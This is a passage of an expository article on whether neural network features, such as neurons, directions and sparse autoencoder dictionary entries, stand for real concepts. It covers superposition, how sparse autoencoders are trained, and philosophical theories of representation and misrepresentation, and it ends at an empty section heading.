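# Whether the Learned Features of Neural Networks Represent Meaningful Concepts

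## What features are and how they are found

A feature is a unit inside a neural network that researchers propose carries meaning. It may be a single neuron, a direction in the space of the network's internal values, or one entry in a learned list of such directions. Researchers give features names such as "French text" or "deception", and use these names to explain how a network reaches its output and to monitor and change certain kinds of behavior. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does through its internal computations. When researchers name a feature, they are claiming that it stands for something in the text or the world, and they can be wrong.

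### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using stored weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. People design the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody chooses in advance what the numbers in the middle of the network will mean. The list that a layer computes for one piece of input is called an activation. An activation with *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space.

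Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer has two main components. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read the running vector and add their results to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced this way of looking at the architecture, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

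h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k], for k = 1 to ℓ

where h(0) is the starting vector. Because components only add to the stream, something that an early layer writes can remain available to much later ones.

Neurons are part of the MLP. The MLP multiplies the running vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then applies a nonlinear function to each one. Each result is the output of one neuron. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The MLP then multiplies the list of outputs by a second matrix to return to the original length.

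The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are special, and researchers say that the middle list has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating its coordinates and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give a network that behaves identically. It therefore makes sense to ask what a particular neuron responds to, but there is little reason to expect the seventeenth number in the residual stream to mean anything by itself.

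### Concepts as directions

Even if single coordinates of the residual stream carry no special meaning, a concept might still correspond to a direction that combines many of them. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction.

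The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction φ, that the concept's strength in an activation h is approximately the dot product φ · h, and that adding φ to the activation pushes the network's behavior toward the concept. (The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If φ has length 1, it measures how far h extends along φ.) A neuron is the special case in which the direction lies along one axis. The concept can be a complicated function of the input. For example, a network may use many layers of nonlinear computation to detect sarcasm, as long as the result is represented by how far the activation extends along one direction.

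Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which linear directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version that covers only some concepts. The evidence favors the weak version. Linear classifiers and edits along single directions often work, but the representations of some concepts, such as days and months, appear to lie on circles instead.

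The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and leans toward one in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and also has a causal role in the concept's presence or expression. They count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, including units that people have no word for. Under their definition, calling something a feature implies that it affects behavior. Most writers use "feature" more loosely, for anything a method finds that looks interpretable.

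### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Early work in mechanistic interpretability concentrated on neurons, some of which seemed easy to interpret. The image classifier InceptionV1, for instance, has neurons that respond to curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a language model neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short name fits such a neuron, and an explanation of the network that relies on it is unclear as well. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), polysemantic neurons were a significant barrier to the original attempt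 to reverse engineer InceptionV1.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space with *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network stores more than *d* features, some of their directions must overlap. A single neuron then lies partly along the directions of many features, which would explain why it responds to all of them.

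When features share dimensions, activating one makes its neighbors appear slightly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Whether sharing is worth the interference depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent features are each active with probability *p* and there is only one dimension to store them in. Storing one and treating the other as always inactive gives an expected squared error of *p*. Storing them in opposite directions on the same line, and using ReLU to separate positive from negative values, fails only when both are active, with an expected squared error of 2*p*². If each feature is active 1% of the time, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

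Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They made artificial inputs of 20 features, each either zero or a random number between 0 and 1, and trained a small network to compress them into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them. Without a ReLU at the output, the network kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU, it did the same when the features were never zero. As the features became zero more often, it began to store additional ones, first in opposite pairs and later in more complicated shapes. The experiment established superposition in a network whose features the experimenters had chosen, and they warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

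### Three features in two dimensions

The effects of overlap are easy to calculate for three unit directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colors: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. A stored color is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the stored point with that feature's direction, with negative values clipped to zero.

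| Active features | Stored point | Readings (red, green, blue) | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because all the interference is negative and clipping removes it. When two features are active at equal strength, both are recovered at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, its reading is zero. When all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input.

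These errors have different causes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that if at most two of the colors are ever present, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture. A better calculation would therefore recover the faint green. In the three-color case, no calculation can recover the mixture because the information is lost. A weak or missing reading thus does not by itself show that a feature is absent from the activation.

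Larger spaces can hold many directions with much less overlap. Among *n* unit directions in *d* dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least √((*n* − *d*)/(*d*(*n* − 1))) in absolute value. For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 0.5, which the color example attains. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.015. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once, so sparsity remains essential. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either on or off. They prove that, if the directions are spread evenly enough, a readout of this kind with a small constant subtracted before clipping can identify every pattern of active features up to a number on the order of √*d*.

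### Why the case for superposition is in dispute

If a layer holds more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron. This argument led researchers to dictionary learning, a family of methods that look for a long list of directions from which any given activation can be rebuilt by adding a few together. Researchers had been using these methods since the 1990s to break natural images into simple parts, some of which resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer and extracted a large number of interpretable features.

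Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons do not establish it. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. Yet the directions are still perpendicular, and there are no more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons also appear in trained toy models that have more than enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Dictionary learning can find readable features even without superposition, so its successes are not evidence for superposition either.

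Some of the experimental support for the superposition hypothesis has also weakened. One small network appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, which suggested that it calculated with overlapping features as well as storing them. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of inputs in the training targets. The advantage vanished when they removed the mixing. Several groups, including Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are more usable than the field had assumed. Other researchers continue to build on the hypothesis, including Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*.

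The dispute over superposition matters because superposition gave researchers a reason to think that the entries of a large dictionary were already parts of the network, hidden by overlap. Without that reason, a dictionary may still be a convenient description of the activations, but researchers need other evidence that its entries belong to the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common tool for dictionary learning on language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units. It is trained on a large collection of activations, without labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model.

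The encoder computes a strength for each dictionary feature. For an activation x,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a learned list of weights and bᵢ a learned constant, usually acting as a threshold. There are many more features than there are numbers in x. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million.

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up directions:

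x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the learned direction of feature i, and c is a learned constant vector. Researchers usually mean dᵢ when they refer to "the direction" of a dictionary feature.

With so many directions available, the SAE could rebuild activations well by using thousands at a time, which would explain little. A sparsity rule prevents this. The original rule, the L1 penalty, charges for the total strength of the active features. Templeton and colleagues minimize the average, over many activations, of

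‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the penalty, and the number λ sets its weight relative to the error. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every strength tiny and every direction long. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but that number does not change under small adjustments to the weights, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

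The L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of one feature at strength 1, along a direction of length 1. If the SAE assigns the feature a strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is therefore lowest at a strength of 0.9, even though a strength of 1 would rebuild the activation perfectly. A popular alternative, the top-k rule, avoids the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs for each activation and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features.

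Training produces the encoder weights, the thresholds, the directions and the constant vector. It also leaves a remainder, x − x̂. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. A complete account of the model's behavior would have to include the remaining variance, which was up to 35 percent. About 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

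Squared error measures the size of an error, not its effect on the model. It heavily penalizes errors along a direction in which activations vary widely, even if that direction hardly affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features on a cluster around one such direction. An SAE whose training also took account of the model's output and later activations used two. Scrambling the direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

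The loss measures how accurate and sparse the reconstruction is, not whether the features are meaningful. The color example shows that an SAE can lower this loss without recovering the features that are really there. Suppose each color is either fully on or off, and red and green often occur together. An SAE can represent the pair by activating its red and green features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also add a fourth direction, call it yellow, that points at the stored point (0.5, 0.87), and reconstruct the point equally perfectly with that one feature for a penalty of λ. If the dictionary is large enough, the loss therefore favors having a yellow feature, along with red and green features that are inactive whenever yellow is active. Shi and colleagues report this pressure in SAEs on real models, where a specific feature can take over some of the cases that a general one should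 cover.

Features are named only after they are found. A person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and proposes a description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss tends to go with interpretable features, and they call the loss a proxy for what they care about.

Transcoders are closely related to SAEs, but they imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output through a wide, sparse layer.

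### Three questions about a named feature

A feature matches a concept if it activates when the concept is present in the input and stays inactive when the concept is absent. The yellow feature does this perfectly.

An SAE can find a feature that the network itself does not contain. Yellow is one such feature, since the plane was built from red, green and blue, and yellow is a by-product of the SAE's penalty. This is clear because the example's features were chosen in advance. A trained language model comes with no list of its features, and a dictionary that rebuilds its activations well may still divide them up differently from the model.

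An activation can contain readable information about a property that no later layer uses. That information might still be useful for monitoring, but identifying it would not explain the network's output. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and observe the result, or trace the computation forward from it.

Shi and colleagues draw finer distinctions, dividing claims into six levels. The lowest is that an activation carries some information about a property, and the highest is that a feature-based account correctly predicts what the network would do under changes not used to build that account. They treat the levels as separate commitments, each needing its own evidence. For example, recovering a feature's direction exactly would still not show how the network uses it.

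## What it takes for an internal state to represent something

Machine learning researchers call almost any intermediate activation a representation. In 2017 the philosopher William Ramsey criticized this habit as "an utterly vacuous outlook". If every state that helps turn an input into an output counts as a representation, then calling a state a representation adds nothing to the claim that it has effects. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, starts from the same complaint. Every network has intermediate states, so the claim that one of them represents French text has to mean more than that the state exists and has effects.

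Philosophers of cognitive science use the word "representation" in a particular kind of explanation, which Yetman contrasts with retrieval from a look-up table. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives correct answers but doesn't include 13 × 12. A system that represents numbers and has a method for combining them can work that out. Representations also unify explanations. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder along many routes, and a description of its nerve firings would differ for each. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers them all. The name of a feature should likewise explain what the network does across many inputs.

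### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, which interpretability researchers often conflate. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, such as a neuron's output or the extent of an activation along some direction. The content is what that state represents, such as dogs or positive sentiment. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content.

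The word "feature" can mean either a part of a network or a property of the input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples of both uses from a 2020 paper on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues, who use the word for parts of the network when they write that weights connect features, and for properties of images when they describe neurons that recognize dog-related features.

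*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two meanings belong to different lines of research. One concerns content, such as whether a language model represents causes in the world or only patterns of words, and the other concerns vehicles, such as whether single neurons or other directions do the representing. The dictionary features of a sparse autoencoder are candidate vehicles, and the names people give them are hypotheses about their content.

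### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property, and turns each into a test. She draws the criteria from conditions that philosophers widely accept, and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) later adopted the criteria in their own account of the field, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

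In one of her examples, researchers train BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that BERT mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if some state inside BERT represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

Harding's test splits the network at one layer. The layers up to the split turn a sentence s into an activation h(s), which the rest of the network, the downstream system, turns into a judgment. The property Z is part of speech. The vehicle is the whole pattern of activations across the task's sentences, because a single activation carries information only by contrast with others that might have occurred.

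The information criterion requires that the activations carry information about Z. Harding measures this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before the activation is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute H(Z | h) directly for a large network, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. The probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its predicted probabilities fit the true labels, cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. An average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences then indicates that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property. A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, because a different probe might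 succeed.

The use criterion requires that the network use this information for its task. Harding's test is to remove the information, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the downstream system decodes parts of speech, so she uses probes as stand-ins for all the ways it plausibly could. The intervention must make every probe less certain. For example, if a probe gives a word a 95% chance of being a verb and a 5% chance of being a noun, an intervention that moves these to 60% and 40% raises its uncertainty from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. An experimenter who overlooks a plausible decoder may wrongly conclude that the network does not use the information, because the downstream system could still be reading it that way.

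The intervention must also leave the results of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Harding considers the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", in which BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose an intervention removes the information about which nouns are singular, and this difference disappears. That suggests BERT used the information, unless the intervention also scrambled the information about which words belong together, which could explain the result instead.

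The misrepresentation criterion requires that the state could represent the property Z incorrectly. To test for an actual error, Harding changes the state so that the predictions of every plausible probe move toward the true label, while leaving other properties unchanged. If the model's output improves, the original state misrepresented Z.

For the waltzes explanation to hold at a given layer, a probe must recover parts of speech from that layer across many sentences, and removing that information must make BERT worse at judging grammar. In the sentence about John, moving the state from "verb" toward "noun" must also raise the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical". Harding defines use separately for each input, but BERT already misjudges the sentence about John, so weakening the false "verb" reading might well improve its judgment. The test for use therefore has to rely on sentences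 that BERT gets right.

No experiment can check every decoder or every other property, so Harding accepts that in practice the evidence comes in degrees. She also allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties a state represents if they occur together so often that no intervention can separate them.

Yetman keeps Harding's information criterion and conditions close to the use criterion, but objects to two other parts of the proposal. Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman argues that a representation should help to explain behavior across a range of tasks, as a map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other. Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether using it succeeds. A map that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays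 on them, while an accurate map misleads someone who holds it upside down.

The upside-down map counts against Harding's test for error, because if downstream components misread a state, correcting the state may not improve the output and may even make it worse. The criterion itself still stands, since it requires only that the state could be wrong. The highway map is wrong about the side streets even if no driver ever notices. Giving up the possibility of error would also make it hard to say what a state represents at all.

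### The disjunction problem

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why correlation is not enough for representation. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog. The dog produces a pattern of reflected light, the light produces an image on the retina, and the image produces the brain state. The state correlates with the light and the retinal image as well as the dog, so correlation alone cannot make it a representation of the dog.

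Now suppose a badly lit horse produces the same state in a person that dogs do. We would naturally say the person mistook a horse for a dog. But the state correlates better with "dog or badly lit horse" than with "dog", and if that is its content, the person made no mistake. The same move can define away any error by adding its cause to the content. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

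The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the problem to neural networks. A direction might activate for horses and also for some cows at night. A researcher who looks only at what activates it might call it polysemantic, but the same activations would also fit a horse feature that is sometimes wrong.

Harding's tests do not by themselves determine whether a state that responds to both dogs and badly lit horses represents "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse", because the experimenter decides which property to test and what its true labels are. The state is wrong about a badly lit horse under the first description but right under the second. The network's task determines which description to use. When the network has to sort dogs from horses, moving the state away from "dog" improves its answer about the badly lit horse, so the state was wrong by the standard of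 that task.

Researchers in different fields draw on such standards to different degrees. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort existing uses of the word "representation" into three levels:

| Level | What counts as a representation | A state that responds to an electrical outlet as it does to faces |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Any state that carries information about something | Represents "face or face-like object", with no error |
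| Usable | A state with information that is relevant to a goal, in a format that later stages could read | Is wrong, if the goal is to identify other people |
| Used | A state that affects later processing or behavior | Is wrong, if it leads to behavior that would suit a face |

A state can represent something at the usable level but not at the used level. For example, a brain area might contain accurate, easily readable information about the direction of moving dots that plays no part in the person's decision about them. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, which serve different kinds of research. However, the information level is not enough to explain a model's mistakes, because no state counts as mistaken at that level.

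### Functions from evolution and from training

Nobody assigned the brain a task, as an experimenter can with a network. Teleosemantic theories appeal instead to functions, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. A heart that has stopped still has this function but is failing to perform it. Likewise, a brain state can have the function of indicating dogs and fail when it responds to a horse.

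Fred Dretske first tried to explain content through information alone, then added functions after running into the disjunction problem. On his later view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan traces a trait's functions to the past effects that explain why it exists today. The heart has the function of pumping blood, but not of making a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive. For Millikan, what a state represents depends on its consumers, the systems that act on it, and on what had to be true for their actions to succeed. Karen Neander emphasizes the producer, the system that generates the state, and what that system has the function of responding to.

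Frogs reportedly hunt worm-shaped pieces of cardboard as readily as worms, and whether they are mistaken depends on whether the producer or the consumer fixes the content of the frog's internal state. If the producer does, the state represents something like a small moving object of a certain shape, and the frog is right about the cardboard. If the consumer does, the state represents food, because swallowing helped ancestral frogs only when food was there, and the frog is wrong. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have known for decades which part of the frog's brain guides prey capture but still dispute what its states represent.

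Theories that rely on evolution have trouble with language models, which did not evolve. Donald Davidson posed a similar puzzle by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. Swampman acts just like the original but has no history that could give its states a function.

Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, allows for other kinds of history. A system has a "task function" if it reliably produces some result in varying circumstances and if a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilized that behavior. An internal state represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps explain how the system performs its task function. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states represent nothing at first but acquire content as Swampman interacts with the world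 and learns from success and failure.

Training gives a network a history of this kind, because it repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss and so keeps states that contribute to lower loss. On the account in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a direction represents horses if training optimized it to activate when horses are present, even if it sometimes activates for something else. Researchers would then have to study what training optimized for, as well as the finished network, to find out what a feature represents.

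A network's task is easier to state than an animal's because developers write down the loss. Harding mentions several complications. Developers usually train a model on one objective and then tune it on others. A model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, and it is unclear whether this counts as a history that stabilizes behavior. Selection also operates on whole models, since developers abandon the less successful ones.

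The loss may also be the wrong standard. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next token. If a writer believes that the Earth is flat, a model that continues the text in line with that belief has made no mistake by this standard, although a user who wanted the truth would disagree.

One commenter on the dialogue rejects functions altogether, arguing that people can mistake a comet for a star even though the distinction never mattered for survival. The commenter proposes looking instead at what a state leads the system to predict. Suppose a "horse" state activates for a cow at night. If the system then confidently expects to see a horse when someone turns on a light, the state was wrong. If it expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the state means "horse or cow at night". This proposal is attractive because experimenters can measure a network's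 predictions. But it explains the content of one state through other states, the predictions, whose content must already be clear. In a language model, the output predictions are about tokens.

### Producers and consumers inside a network

The dispute about the frog also arises for features. Researchers name a feature from the texts that activate it, and those texts are evidence about what produces it. Steering, in which researchers add the feature and watch the output, gives evidence about what consumes it. These two kinds of evidence can suggest different names. For example, a feature that activates on angry messages might make the reply more apologetic. It represents anger in the input if we judge by its producers, but it might represent the need for an apology if we judge by its consumers.

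Landau and Keren hold that a state's function depends on the subsystems that use it as well as on its causes. They therefore see mechanistic interpretability as essential for finding out what language models represent.

Evidence about how a state is used is not enough either. Baker and colleagues describe people who put on glasses with prisms that flip the image and then reach to the wrong side of an object. Their visual system still contains information about the object's location, but the connection between vision and reaching is wrong for the new situation. Someone who looked only at the reaching could not tell whether the visual state was wrong or whether it was correct but used wrongly to guide the arm.

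Two networks can treat the same inputs as similar without this showing what any of their states stands for, or which of a state's activations are errors. Landau and Keren raise this objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, larger models arrange their inputs in increasingly similar ways because they approach the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren add that some of the similarity may be accidental. Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that spurious similarity grows with model size, and that much of the reported convergence disappeared when they corrected for it.

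### Content from a role in a computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from the computation that the whole network performs, rather than from a state's causes or history. It describes a computation as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others.

Their example comes from research on animal and infant cognition. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the same relation holds within each pair. The answer is yes for two circles and two squares, because both pairs match, and no for two circles and a square with a star. A simple algorithm for this task records whether the first pair matches in a variable B₁ and whether the second pair matches in a variable B₂, then outputs whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

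A network implements the algorithm if its states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. For instance, changing B₂ from "different" to "same" reverses the algorithm's answer, so the corresponding change inside the network must reverse the network's answer too.

The authors illustrate this with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. Its inputs are four numbers, and two of its hidden neurons compare the last two:

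H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₃ and x₄ are equal, both neurons output zero. Otherwise one of them is positive, so B₂ is "same" exactly when the two outputs are equal. Neither neuron alone represents sameness, since H₃ is also zero whenever x₃ is smaller than x₄. The vehicle is the pair of neurons, and its content comes from its place between the inputs and the answer. In a network trained on the task, Geiger and others could not match the variables to groups of neurons in this way. They succeeded after rotating the activation space, so the vehicles lay along directions other than those of individual neurons.

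Causal abstraction accounts well for information and use, but error is harder to account for. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm except on one particular pair of different objects. That pair puts the network into the state it normally has for matching pairs, and the network gives the wrong answer. The original algorithm fits this network only approximately. A rival algorithm, identical except that its version of B₂ also takes the value "same" for that pair, fits it perfectly. Strictly, then, the network implements the rival. This brings back the disjunction problem, because the network's internal state correctly represents "the same, or that one pair", when it seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the two objects as the same.

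Geiger and colleagues give several reasons to prefer the original algorithm. It is simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict behavior better in general. It also describes what the network is moving toward if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. They conclude that an intermediate state can misrepresent something only if researchers may prefer a less accurate abstraction to a more accurate one.

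They also emphasize generalization. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails, the internal state represented sameness only within a narrow domain. Generalization can show that a network learned to compare, but it cannot rule out the rival algorithm, which makes the same predictions about arrows. Researchers have to choose between the two based on simplicity or how the network learns, for example whether further training removes the exception. They also have to limit which translations they accept, because without a limit almost any network would count as implementing any algorithm.

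### Whether the content is the world or text

Geiger and colleagues take the contents of a network's inputs and outputs for granted and explain only the contents of its internal states. A language model trained on text receives and produces tokens, so it is unclear how its internal states could be about anything except text.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) traces this worry to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The dictionary defines each word with other Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same problem, even though they compute with vectors instead of symbols. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors' positions are not arbitrary, but those contexts also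 consist of text.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five notions of grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. It takes the problem to be about referential grounding, the connection between a state and the thing it refers to. It argues that some language models have this grounding because they stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world. This applies particularly to models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. The paper also argues that training on images is not necessary for grounding, and that it is not sufficient either, because a model could learn which pictures go with which captions and still lack the right relations. It does not claim that a grounded model understands anything.

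Shea's notion of a task function suggests why human feedback might matter. In pretraining, a state that carries information about Paris helps the model predict what people write about Paris. If raters reward correct answers, training also preserves the state because it matches facts about Paris. A skeptic can answer that training responds only to the ratings, so the state's function may be to track what raters will approve. This is again a disjunction problem, and it is hardest to resolve where raters share a false belief. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) takes the middle position that language models may have a derivative form of reference, acquired through human language.

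Another family of theories bases content on shared structure, as when the distances on a map match the distances in a city. Yetman discusses a relevant experiment on color by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022). They gave a GPT model 60 examples of numerical color codes with their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colors from elsewhere. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. When they instead rotated the whole set of pairs, so that each code had a new name but the relations between the colors stayed the same, the model still reached 36%.

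The rotated pairs are unlikely to occur in any training text, so memorization cannot easily explain the result. The model seems to have learned how colors relate to one another. But the rotation also shows why structure may not be enough for reference. The same relations fit the colors in more than one way, so the relations alone don't determine which shade "red" refers to.

### Whether a feature can stand for a whole proposition

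Most feature names, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception", stand for concepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers also need to know which propositions a model represents, where a proposition is something that can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers need to know the model's attitude to the proposition too. A model that represents a group of people as unsuccessful might believe this, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers proposes the long-term aim of "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

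A sparse autoencoder adds dictionary features together, and a sum has no order. If "dog", "man" and "bite" were the only active features, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would give the same activation. The network could distinguish the sentences by having a separate feature for a dog that bites, or by storing the words' roles at different token positions. Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether and how models build representations of facts from representations of objects and properties.

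On one standard view, propositions are structures composed of concepts, and a single feature has no separate parts that could correspond to those concepts. Chalmers allows for simpler cases, such as a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. They include maps and other representations that do not resemble sentences, and a system can have them whether or not it has a mind. By this standard, even a part-of-speech feature could represent the simple proposition that this word is a verb, and Harding's test for error checks whether that proposition is false.

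The thermostat also shows that content does not determine attitude. Its reading and its setting are both about temperature, but the thermostat uses them differently. Belief may have further requirements. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a state in a language model is more belief-like the better it satisfies the conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. A feature named "deception" might activate when a model reads a story about a liar, suspects a user of lying, or is about to mislead someone. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out what later components do with the feature.

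## Judging a feature by what makes it fire

Researchers usually name a feature by finding the passages of text that activate it most strongly and looking for what those passages have in common. The method needs no labels and applies equally to neurons, dictionary features and arbitrary directions. However, the name depends on which text the researchers searched, how many of the top passages they read and what they accepted as a common theme.

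### From examples to a description

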